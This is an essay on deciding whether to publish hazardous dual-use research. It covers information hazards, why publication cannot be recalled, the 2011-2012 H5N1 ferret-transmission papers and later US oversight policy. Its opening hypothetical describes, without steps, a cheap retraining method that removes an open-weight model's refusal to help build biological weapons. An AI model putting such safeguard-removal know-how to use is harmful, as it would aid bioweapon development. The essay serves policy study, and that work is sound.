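# Deciding whether to publish hazardous research when publication cannot be undone

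## What hazardous disclosure is and why it cannot be undone

Hazardous disclosure is the release of true research results that could help someone cause serious harm. Researchers who study dangerous viruses or computer security have long faced this problem, and artificial intelligence researchers now face it too. Much of this work is dual-use research, meaning that its results can be used for both good and harm, so researchers' good intentions do not settle whether they should publish.

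In a hypothetical case, a university team has finished a manuscript describing a cheap way to retrain an AI model that anyone can download, so that it gives competent help with building a biological weapon. The model refuses to give this help as released. The conference deadline is on Friday, and the organisers post every submission online that night. If the team submits, developers and governments learn that a safeguard they count on does not work, and so does everyone else. If it waits, the next deadline is six months away, another group may publish first, and developers go on trusting the safeguard in the meantime.

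### Finding, method and artefact

The manuscript contains a finding (retraining defeats the safeguard) and a method (how to do the retraining). The team also has an artefact, the retrained model, on its own machines. In other fields the artefact might be a dataset, a program or a virus sample. The team can release any of the three without the others. It could announce the finding but withhold the method, or describe the method but withhold the model. It could also put the model online without explanation, and users would then need only the skill to run it.

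Some researchers publish part of their results and withhold the rest. In 2013, a team that believed it had discovered a new type of botulinum toxin reported the discovery but, with the journal's consent, kept the genetic sequence out of public databases (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*). Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argues that a team that assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA could have reported how well the virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning where it came from. Of the 54 papers on AI hacking agents that *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers, 27 were published with their code or prompts and 27 without. Cryptography allows an even finer split through zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a claim is true without revealing why.

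In AI, the most important artefact is usually a model's weights, also called parameters. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download and alter them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

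The imaginary team has an elicitation method, a technique that brings out abilities a model does not show by default. It can be as simple as a well-chosen prompt or access to software tools, or as involved as further training. A training recipe, by contrast, is the combination of data, algorithm and settings used to train a model with a given ability. Someone with an elicitation method still needs a model to apply it to. With a recipe, they can train their own model instead of obtaining the original, if they have the computing power.

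### Information hazards and attention hazards

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Bostrom (2011), who defines it in *Information Hazards* as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Read literally, this definition covers almost everything. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written for the research organisation RAND, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) limit their concern to information that someone could misapply with little or no modification and with broad consequences for health, the environment or national security.

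Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which a well-prepared reader can develop without being given the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to achieve it, and Bostrom gives the nuclear bomb as an example. A team that announces its finding can therefore help others reproduce it, even if it withholds the method.

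An attention hazard is the risk that publicity points malicious people to an idea they had overlooked. It can arise from facts already in print. Attackers have to search among countless ways to do harm, and experts who announce what worries them most do much of that searching for them. Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases. Japan took the West's public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that such weapons were useful, and built its own. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. In the horsepox case, as Esvelt points out, specialists already knew that laboratories had assembled far larger genomes, but the news coverage explained the implication to everyone else.

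An attacker who already has the idea can find details in the open literature. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, drew on articles in *Science* and medical journals for an anthrax programme. The programme got as far as a rudimentary laboratory, but the planned release never happened. Papers seldom convey tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a written method leaves out, and Lewis and colleagues count the need for it among the barriers to misusing biology.

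Suppression can also draw attention. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. It is hard to know how often this happens because successful suppressions leave no news stories to count, a point made in notes compiled by Nonlinear, an organisation that starts projects on long-term risks.

### Why nobody can recall a publication

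If holding the manuscript back turns out to be a mistake, the team can publish in the spring instead of the autumn, having lost half a year. Once the team publishes, no later step can take the method out of circulation, even if publishing turns out to be a mistake.

Delaying publication can harm people who needed a warning. A warning about a bad design also helps most before everyone has built on it, so a long enough delay can do more harm than publication would have. But a team can still decide either way while it waits, and it loses that choice once it publishes. Lewis and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

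Reading a paper online means copying it, and the author has no control over the copies. On arXiv, where many AI researchers post preprints (manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed), nobody can completely remove a paper once the site has announced it. Under the rules in *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal adds a new version with a notice, and the full text of earlier versions stays available. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers into a dataset for studying retractions. The biology server bioRxiv allows removal in very rare cases, including when the text endangers the public (*Preprint withdrawals*, 2023), but it can delete only its own copy, and search engines and other outside services also index preprints. A specialist who has heard the central technique explained in a twenty-minute talk can also use it from memory, without a copy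 of the paper.

Retracting a paper labels it but leaves its content unchanged, and the label is often missing where the content is reused. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of retracted papers and found that 53% were cited at least a year after retraction. Gracia also found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training language models, and for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool, and an AI model did the reading. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, found that three open-weight models without web access each described more than 80% of 161 well-known retracted papers as not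 retracted. Journals generally retract papers because they are wrong or fraudulent, so the label would not help with a paper that is correct and dangerous, even if every copy carried it.

A language model trained on a paper may restate its content to people who would never have found the paper, and developers have no reliable way to remove that content from the model. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried several methods of "unlearning", further training meant to remove particular knowledge. They applied the methods to one set of questions about claims in scientific papers, then tested the models on a second set about the same claims, worded differently. In one test on computer science papers, exact answers to the first set fell from 94% to 58%, while exact answers to the second fell only from 89% to 88%. Another method,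 used on a different model and on medical claims, lowered results on both sets, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65 to 47.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise treats an ability as extremely hard to remove once a model has it, and favours filtering the data before training. Filtering works for developers who know what to filter and do it. *ConceptGuard* (2026) adds that hazardous knowledge often enters through web-scale training or when outsiders later retrain the model, and developers have little control over either.

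Like a published paper, a model's open weights cannot be taken back once people have downloaded them. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Closed weights are safer, but a model can still be copied through distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. This requires enough of the stronger model's answers but no access to its weights, and the copy keeps working after the developer shuts the original down. Countermeasures after a leak can reduce the harm, but they do not make the information secret again.

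A team may have little time to decide whether to publish, because someone else often makes the results public first. The US National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) notes that talks, preprints and blogs make results available long before formal publication. The dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 started with a conference talk. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* opens with a thought experiment in which a group of scientists accidentally creates a terrible virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

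Rediscovery, in which someone else reaches a withheld result independently, ends the secret as surely as a leak would. In computer security, researchers customarily tell the maker of faulty software about a flaw before they tell the public. This creates a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a finding and the public does not. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) warns that AI agents can now find the same flaw independently and cheaply, which shortens the window.

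### The case for openness and the case for holding back

Most scientists favour openness by default, with good reason, because publication lets other laboratories repeat an experiment and catch its mistakes. The botulinum team withheld its sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against the new toxin. Withholding it also kept most laboratories from checking that claim or developing a treatment. When other researchers obtained strains of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

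Publishing hazardous research also helps people defend against the hazard. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears about smallpox. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because it thought another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Some experts credit the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

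Scientists' careers also depend on getting credit for their work. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told a committee of the National Academies in 2016 that uncertainty about being able to publish may keep young scientists out of a field. He also thought that sharing redacted results with a select group was unworkable. Someone would have to hold the data and decide who may see them, and universities would need a way to keep them confidential.

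Secrecy also does harm that isn't visible in any single case. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who held that access to secrets becomes a source of status and power, so insiders come to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought openness was the better policy even for military strength. Bostrom also warns of what he calls a norm hazard, in which convenient exceptions endanger the fragile habit of truthful reporting.

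The case for withholding hazardous research is that thousands of readers may each get a little use out of a paper, but a single capable and malicious reader could cause a catastrophe. Where the worst outcome is a pandemic, faster progress in one subfield does not justify even a modest rise in the odds. Much of the benefit also doesn't depend on publishing to the whole world. Usually only a few people are able to build a defence, and a team can brief them privately or through vetted access, which means giving sensitive material only to applicants whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

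Present habits strongly favor disclosure. Esvelt observes that anyone with an internet connection can look up the genetic blueprints of viruses that might kill millions. He deliberately left the references out of that paragraph because every citation makes such material a little easier to find. Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish, so a researcher deciding alone has strong personal reasons to submit.

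Both arguments can be right, because they mostly concern different papers. Nearly all research carries no risk that would justify secrecy, and it should be open by default. The disagreement is about the few results that do carry such a risk, and about who can recognise them. Campbell reported that *Nature* had seen a need for technical risk assessment in six papers from 2015 and 2016, and had rejected none of them because of risk. That count alone doesn't show whether none of the six was dangerous enough to reject or whether editors find it very hard to turn down a finished manuscript.

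## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 the US government asked two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. The journals agreed in principle, on one condition, and the scientists reluctantly went along. By the end of June 2012 both papers had been published with the methods included. The process is unusually well documented because the board that advised the government published its reasons along with those of its outvoted members.

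### Two experiments and a conference talk

The papers concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that had devastated poultry flocks across Asia. Doctors had confirmed only about 600 human cases by early 2012, but nearly 60% of those patients had died, as Cohen (2012) reported in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*. The virus rarely spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so easily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funded two teams to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other.

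Both teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for people. Fouchier's team altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's used a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus. The finding was that H5N1 could become airborne among mammals, and the method was the set of genetic changes and how to produce them. The artefacts were the altered viruses, which stayed in the teams' high-security laboratories.

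Fouchier made the finding public himself, at a flu conference in Malta on 12 September 2011. According to *H5N1*, an online timeline of the affair, he informed the NIH and the Dutch government at the end of that month. By then *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* had covered the talk, but no security body had looked at the results.

Fouchier's early descriptions of the virus were alarming. *Science versus Spin* (Sandman, 2012) traces how they changed. The conference newspaper quoted him as saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and *New Scientist* reported that it killed the ferrets that caught it. In November he told a *Science* reporter that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In January 2012 ABC News wrote that all 40 ferrets in the experiment had died, and neither Fouchier nor his institution publicly disputed this at the time.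 For five months, these statements were most of what the public knew. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, infers that Fouchier was first trying to arouse interest and only later wanted to calm people down, but this is a guess about his motives.

### The first recommendation

In October the NIH sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. The board cannot block publication. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, which first ran in *Nature* in May 2012, describes the board's review. Members began receiving copies by courier on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after review. Over the next five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On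 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The government announced this advice on 20 December.

The board was unanimous, and it had never recommended a restriction before. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board during the H5N1 review, said afterwards that he wished the board had taken longer over those two papers.

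The members explained their reasoning in *Science* in January 2012, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wanted the finding published because nobody had been sure before these experiments that H5N1 could spread between mammals, and health officials could now prepare for it. But they worried that the method might help a government, a group or a single person to make a similar virus and start a pandemic worse than that of 1918. They thought that publishing the result without the details would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the risk.

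Some members came to this view reluctantly. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, told *Nature* that redaction had struck him as a slippery slope until the evidence convinced him that the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, supported the research but repeatedly pointed out that nobody could take the details back once they were published. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the board also feared the details would draw more laboratories into the work, making an accidental release more likely.

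On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. In the same statement, they defended the safety and importance of their work (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They extended the pause several times and ended it in January 2013. The pause did not settle what should happen to the two manuscripts.

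### Why the redaction plan collapsed

The journals' editors would consider printing the papers without certain data only if flu researchers and health officials had a way to obtain the full versions, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The NIH announced in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) that the government was working on a way to give them access.

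The government had no system for sending such information to a small, vetted group. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that it would need one. He says in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that he told the board this, to no effect. Keim thought that working out the distribution was not the board's job.

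Export law then made the task harder. The United States and the Netherlands both restrict the export of equipment and information that could be used to make weapons. Basic research results are normally exempt, but only if scientists share them openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that the two teams lost this exemption when they agreed to limit who could read their papers, and so could not freely discuss the work with colleagues overseas. When the board met again in March, officials needed export licences from both governments before foreign experts in the room could read the new drafts. The experts read them on paper and handed them back. Holding a manuscript back for safety therefore made it harder to send to a Dutch or Indonesian health laboratory.

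Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed on a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the resulting benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their original viruses through the WHO's network. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, could easily see redaction as rich countries keeping the results for themselves. Losing these countries' cooperation might have led to missed outbreaks that did more harm than redaction could have prevented, though nobody estimated either.

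The WHO brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They read full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and concluded that redaction was not workable for these two. Some pointed out that no channel existed for sharing the withheld details, and that a new one would have to reach many groups in many countries without leaking. They added that the techniques were widely known, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. The group preferred full publication, after a delay in which the WHO would explain the work to the public and experts would review its safety.

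The Geneva meeting had a narrow remit and a narrow membership. It looked for practical answers on access and storage, and did not try to weigh the overall risks and benefits. It did not resolve the dispute, because the US government still held to the board's advice.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought that nobody should have funded the experiments, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers and that restricting them would gain little. Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, quote him as saying that information "not born classified can't be reborn as classified".

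Redaction may still have been a sound idea in principle. The plan needed a list of trusted readers, a legal basis for sending them the data and agreement among governments, and officials tried to arrange all three in a few months, after the finding was already in the news. Even after the second vote, Keim and several other members said controlled access would have been their first choice. The botulinum team's redaction the next year was simpler because there was only one sequence to withhold and the journal was willing.

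### The second vote

Public understanding of Fouchier's virus changed between the two reviews. At a meeting of the American Society for Microbiology in Washington on 29 February, he presented figures that Cohen reported in detail. The virus had spread from four infected ferrets to three of the four in neighbouring cages, but less readily than seasonal flu does. In another experiment, one of eight ferrets became severely ill and none died. Very high doses did kill ferrets, but ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not become severely ill.

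Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded both studies, said the new account clarified the old data much more than it added new data. *Science* afterwards contacted seven board members, who all said that at first sight it had not changed their minds. Casadevall worried that a virus able to spread between mammals now existed and might mix with others in unpredictable ways.

The board met at the NIH on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Members had two hours to read them in silence. They heard from both teams and reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours. They also received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild. NIH director Francis Collins told them that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly.

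The 18 voting members present agreed unanimously that Kawaoka's paper should be published in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

Both camps started from the board's rule, which favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term danger, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. They also agreed that international cooperation mattered and that the government needed better oversight of such research and, urgently, a channel for sharing sensitive results.

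They disagreed about whether Fouchier's data met the test. The majority found that the data were "not immediately enabling", because the genetic changes in the papers did not appear to yield a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The minority found the data immediately and directly enabling. They thought the altered virus spread between ferrets as Fouchier's team claimed, and seemed to be as harmful as the natural strain it came from, which kills people.

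The two camps interpreted the same ferret results differently. According to the board's later report, one author clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers infected them directly, and that the same was true of the natural virus. This could be reassuring, since airborne infection was mild, or it could suggest that the virus had gained the ability to spread without losing any of its natural virulence. Only an outbreak could have shown which interpretation was right for humans. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, took the second view. He saw no new data that weakened the evidence for transmission or suggested that the virus was less virulent than its parent.

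They also disagreed about surveillance (the routine testing of viruses from birds, other animals and people). The majority thought that knowing which genetic changes mattered could help laboratories recognise dangerous strains in the field, assess the risk from those already circulating and choose strains for vaccines. Unpublished field data had strengthened this view. The minority doubted that H5N1 would acquire the same changes in nature as in the laboratory, and feared that officials would watch for the published changes and miss others. They also thought the existing system was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread. They judged the benefits to be real but unlikely to arrive soon.

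The twelve members in the majority judged the data in Fouchier's paper safe to publish, but on the condition that the paper leave out any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. In a letter to the board after the meeting, Osterholm wrote that Fouchier had told them of a further result of exactly that kind, and that it would surely be the next manuscript to come before them.

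Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, favoured publishing both papers. Yet Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, quotes him as arguing that, under uncertainty, those who want to publish should have to show that the risks are insignificant. That is close to Osterholm's precautionary outlook, although the two men disagreed about whether to publish the papers.

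So the split was mostly about facts, though perhaps not entirely. The board conceded in a later report that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments", and words like "near-term" and "significant" leave room for unstated value judgments. Sandman also noticed that experts' opinions on separate technical questions, such as how well ferrets predict human disease and how many mild human cases had gone uncounted, tended to line up with their opinion on publication. Those questions have no scientific link, so a fair number of experts should have had mixed answers, but Sandman found hardly any. Some experts may have chosen a side on publication before forming their views on the facts.

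The reassuring facts also supported publication less than they seemed to. Enemark observes that if the virus was mild, publishing the papers was less dangerous, but preparing for a pandemic was also less valuable because the pandemic would be less severe. Sandman found that some supporters of publication argued both that H5N1 was not especially dangerous and that the papers were crucial for averting a horrific pandemic.

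Some board members also complained about the procedure. Osterholm called the presentations one-sided and designed to favour publication. The board's director at the NIH disputed this. Relman said he had too little time to assess new data that no one had peer reviewed. The NIH had funded the experiments, ran the board and paid for many members' research. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he voted with his conscience. Fauci called the idea that the NIH would retaliate preposterous.

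Above all, the options had changed. In November members could choose redaction with controlled access, and all of them did. Imperiale told NPR that in March they learned it would be impossible to share the redacted details with only some people, which left full publication or none. In its later report, the board said only that officials had not yet found a mechanism for this and were still looking. Either way, the 12 to 6 vote was between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so it is poor evidence that the members had come to think redaction worse than full release.

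In April the US health secretary and Collins accepted the advice. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) cited the papers' direct usefulness for present and future surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still could not submit his paper. The Dutch government had learned of the project's significance largely through the debate in the United States. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), a presentation to a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, describes an export licence as the only instrument officials thought they had. A 2009 European Union regulation covers transfers of listed technology out of the EU, including electronic ones, and its list includes highly pathogenic H5 viruses. Sending the manuscript to *Science* in Washington therefore counted as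 an export. No European government had ever applied the rule to a scientific manuscript. Breaking it carried a penalty of up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

Fouchier told NPR that once he formally submitted the paper, *Science* would have a right under the US Constitution to print it, so the Dutch government had to act before then. He maintained that he needed no licence, but applied for one under protest after officials held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts in The Hague. The government granted it on 27 April, citing freedom of research, health and safety, and the American board's favourable advice. *Science* published the paper on 21 June.

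Erasmus Medical Center went to court over the principle. The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions. The district court in Haarlem rejected them on 20 September 2013. It reasoned that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by identifying the particular changes that mattered, and that *Science* would otherwise have been unlikely to want the paper. It also held that the work was not basic research, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal. It added that researchers may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic, since that would undermine the state's duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

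In mid-2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled this ruling without deciding whether it was right. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received his licence and so had suffered no loss. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that researchers must still apply for a licence. Someone who objected would have to go to court before applying, because a successful applicant has nothing to appeal.

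The case shows that export control is poorly suited to scientific results. A paper in a Dutch journal for Dutch readers would formally need no licence, though people abroad could read it online within minutes. A conference talk might need one, and van der Bruggen thought it a bit ridiculous to apply for permission to speak in Malta. Fouchier had already given that talk by the time the government intervened. Under the law, officials could also only say yes or no, which put them in the same position as the American board in March.

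### What happened after publication

Fouchier, who supported publication, said that if laboratories spotted such a virus in the field, officials could try to eradicate it on the spot. If that failed, he said, they would already have tested vaccines and drugs against it and would gain months. Keim doubted even then that anyone would catch the virus in time or that the vaccines and drugs would be good enough.

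Laboratories do look for the kind of genetic warning signs that the papers described. In a 2018 paper, *Human Clade 2.3.4.4 A/H5N6 Influenza Virus Lacks Mammalian Adaptation Markers*, Herfst, Mok and colleagues studied a related bird flu virus from a human patient. It lacked the markers of adaptation to mammals and did not spread through the air between ferrets. The majority had hoped that genetic data would match a virus's behaviour in this way. However, this is only one virus, and the study came from Fouchier's own group, which still ran the ferret test rather than relying on the markers alone.

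The published markers may help a laboratory decide which viruses to test first, but health agencies still need to test live viruses in animals. When the first known human case of another strain, H5N5, appeared in the United States, a team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention infected ferrets with the virus rather than relying on its genetic sequence. The virus caused fatal disease in the ferrets but did not spread through the air (Pulit-Penaloza, Belser and colleagues, 2026, *Risk assessment of avian influenza A(H5N5) virus from the first human case*).

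Natural viruses have since confirmed the finding itself. *Risk assessment of a highly pathogenic H5N1 influenza virus from mink* (2024) describes an H5N1 virus from mink that spread through the air to two of four ferrets in one experiment. An H5N1 virus with some ability to spread this way between mammals has therefore arisen naturally, and the board was right to call that a real prospect. The minority's doubt about whether such viruses evolve by the route the laboratories identified still stands.

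The outbreaks in cattle since 2024 were an obvious chance for the promised benefits to appear, but there seems to be no published case in which the 2012 data led officials to contain one of these outbreaks or prepare a vaccine sooner. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* (2025) argues that too little is known about where the virus might go next, and that scientists need to study viruses a few changes away from existing strains as well as the strains themselves. It attributes the shortage of such work to cautious regulation and public hostility to virology since COVID-19. Supporters of the 2012 papers can read this as proof that such research is needed. It also suggests that two published routes to transmission, however valuable, left most of the question open, much as the minority expected.

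Nobody has publicly reported an attack, or an attempt at one, that drew on either paper. This is evidence against the more dramatic fears of 2012. If publication had created a 20% chance of misuse each year, the chance of fourteen years without misuse would be about 4%. But it would be nearly 50% if the yearly chance were 5%, and 87% if it were 1%. A 1% yearly risk of a deliberate pandemic would still be appalling, and it is hard to distinguish from no risk after only fourteen years without one.

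Even that arithmetic holds only if any misuse would have come to light. A state weapons programme would keep its reading of the papers secret, and a small group that tried and failed might leave no trace. The minority's claim was in any case about what the data would enable, not whether anyone would act on it. If no one has, capable people may not have wanted to, or those who wanted to may have lacked the skill. Enemark cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the use of such knowledge depends heavily on organisation and management, which a paper does not supply. If lack of skill has been the barrier, the absence of known misuse so far is weak evidence about the future, because the techniques get easier and the papers remain available.

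Such work may be more likely to do harm through accidents, and by the time of the court rulings virologists were arguing mainly about that risk. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of at least one laboratory infection approaches 20% over ten years. Redacting the two papers might have lowered that chance by keeping some laboratories out of the field, but it would not have made the existing viruses any safer. In the following years the US government turned its attention to which experiments to fund. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had sat on the board, found in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such experiments.

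## Catching a hazardous finding early and settling who decides

The US biosecurity board saw the H5N1 manuscripts only after the altered viruses had been made, when it was too late to advise on whether to do the experiments. The first step is therefore to consider, before research begins, whether it could produce a hazardous finding, and to agree then on who would decide what happens to that finding.

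### Why the manuscript stage is too late

A team with a finished manuscript has spent its grant and wants something to show for it. Co-authors, colleagues and perhaps a seminar audience know the method, so withholding the paper means relying on all of them to keep quiet. When its project began, the university team with the Friday deadline could still have tried its retraining on a safeguard that protects something harmless. That might have exposed the same weakness without producing a model that helps with biological weapons.

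Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues note in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) that many concerns come to light only when researchers write up their results. Few journals are ready for them. The National Academies cite a 2011 survey in which 7.7% of 155 journals had a written policy on dual-use research. In a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors, only 11 had any experience with biosecurity review, and none had ever rejected a paper on biosecurity grounds.

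Preprints have pushed review even later. A journal can withhold a text only while it is unpublished, and Smith and Sandbrink (2022) point out in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that authors can now post their work before any editor has read it. They compared the stated policies of three large servers. medRxiv, which carries medical research, screened for dual-use studies. bioRxiv screened for biosecurity risks but still hosted several papers on engineering viruses. arXiv's description of its moderation didn't mention safety or security, and at least one paper that bioRxiv had declined over public health concerns later appeared on arXiv. Authors have little reason to choose the stricter server. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that if one server flags a paper, the others should refuse it until experts have reviewed it. This is feasible because there are only a few large servers, but authors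 could still post the paper on a personal website.

They would rather see review happen when researchers design a study or apply for funding. In a registered report, for example, a journal reviews the methods before the work starts and promises to publish whatever the results. A biosecurity expert could read the plan at the same time and suggest a safer design, or advise against the study. However, registered reports suit studies that test a stated hypothesis, and hazardous work is more often exploratory. A reviewer who reads the plan cannot know what the team will find, so someone has to check again later.

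### US oversight policies, 2012 to 2026

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, the day the biosecurity board met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. It has rewritten the rules several times since, and each version has dealt mainly with experiments.

| Policy | What it covers | Who has to act | Experiment or publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins | Agencies that fund or conduct research | Experiment, though the plan for reducing risk could cover publication |
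| 2014 | The same experiments, at institutions with federal funding | Researchers and their institutions | Experiment, with the same provision for publication |
| 2017 | Creating or using enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Federal departments, before funding | Experiment |
| 2024 | Listed agents, plus experiments that make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | Researchers, institutions and funding agencies | Experiment |
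| 2026 | Work that could make any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways | Researchers, institutions, funding agencies and an independent review body | Experiment, with mostly optional steps on publication |

The first two policies required an agency that found a risk to agree with the researcher or institution on a plan to reduce it. According to the National Academies, this plan could settle where, when and how widely to communicate the results. The policies' fixed list of agents covered plenty of harmless work and missed some worrying work. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, who had taken opposite sides over Fouchier's paper, jointly pointed to a 2005 study that modelled an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The study involved no laboratory work, and nobody in such a field would routinely meet a biosafety reviewer.

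The 2024 policy never took effect. President Trump signed an executive order rescinding it on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a workshop in October 2024 where 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff discussed the policy. Participants supported its aims but found the text so vague that two institutions could follow it and reach different answers. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers invited the participants, so they may not be typical, but they were the people who would have had to make the policy work.

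The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on 20 July, is much stricter. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread, and that could seriously harm society. The H5N1 experiments would very likely fall under this ban. Research that only might have such a result can still get funding, but an independent body must review it first, if possible within 90 days.

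Most of the checks happen before a project is funded. Lead researchers state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and an official at their institution certifies the application. If the work might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps analyse the risks and benefits. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is harmless. Researchers who get a dangerous result unexpectedly must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report one can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

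The policy's one paragraph on publication places no obligations on journals. If a journal wants authors to declare such research in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions and any information restrictions attached to the grant. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review for these manuscripts. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, adds that the government does not intend to impede publication.

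Other clauses matter more for publication. The plan that researchers agree to before funding can include warning a publisher before they submit and limiting what information they share. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The definition of serious harm to society also includes information hazards, so a reviewer could object to an experiment because of what the paper would reveal. The government has thus moved much of its influence over publication into the terms of the grant, which are set while researchers can still change their plans.

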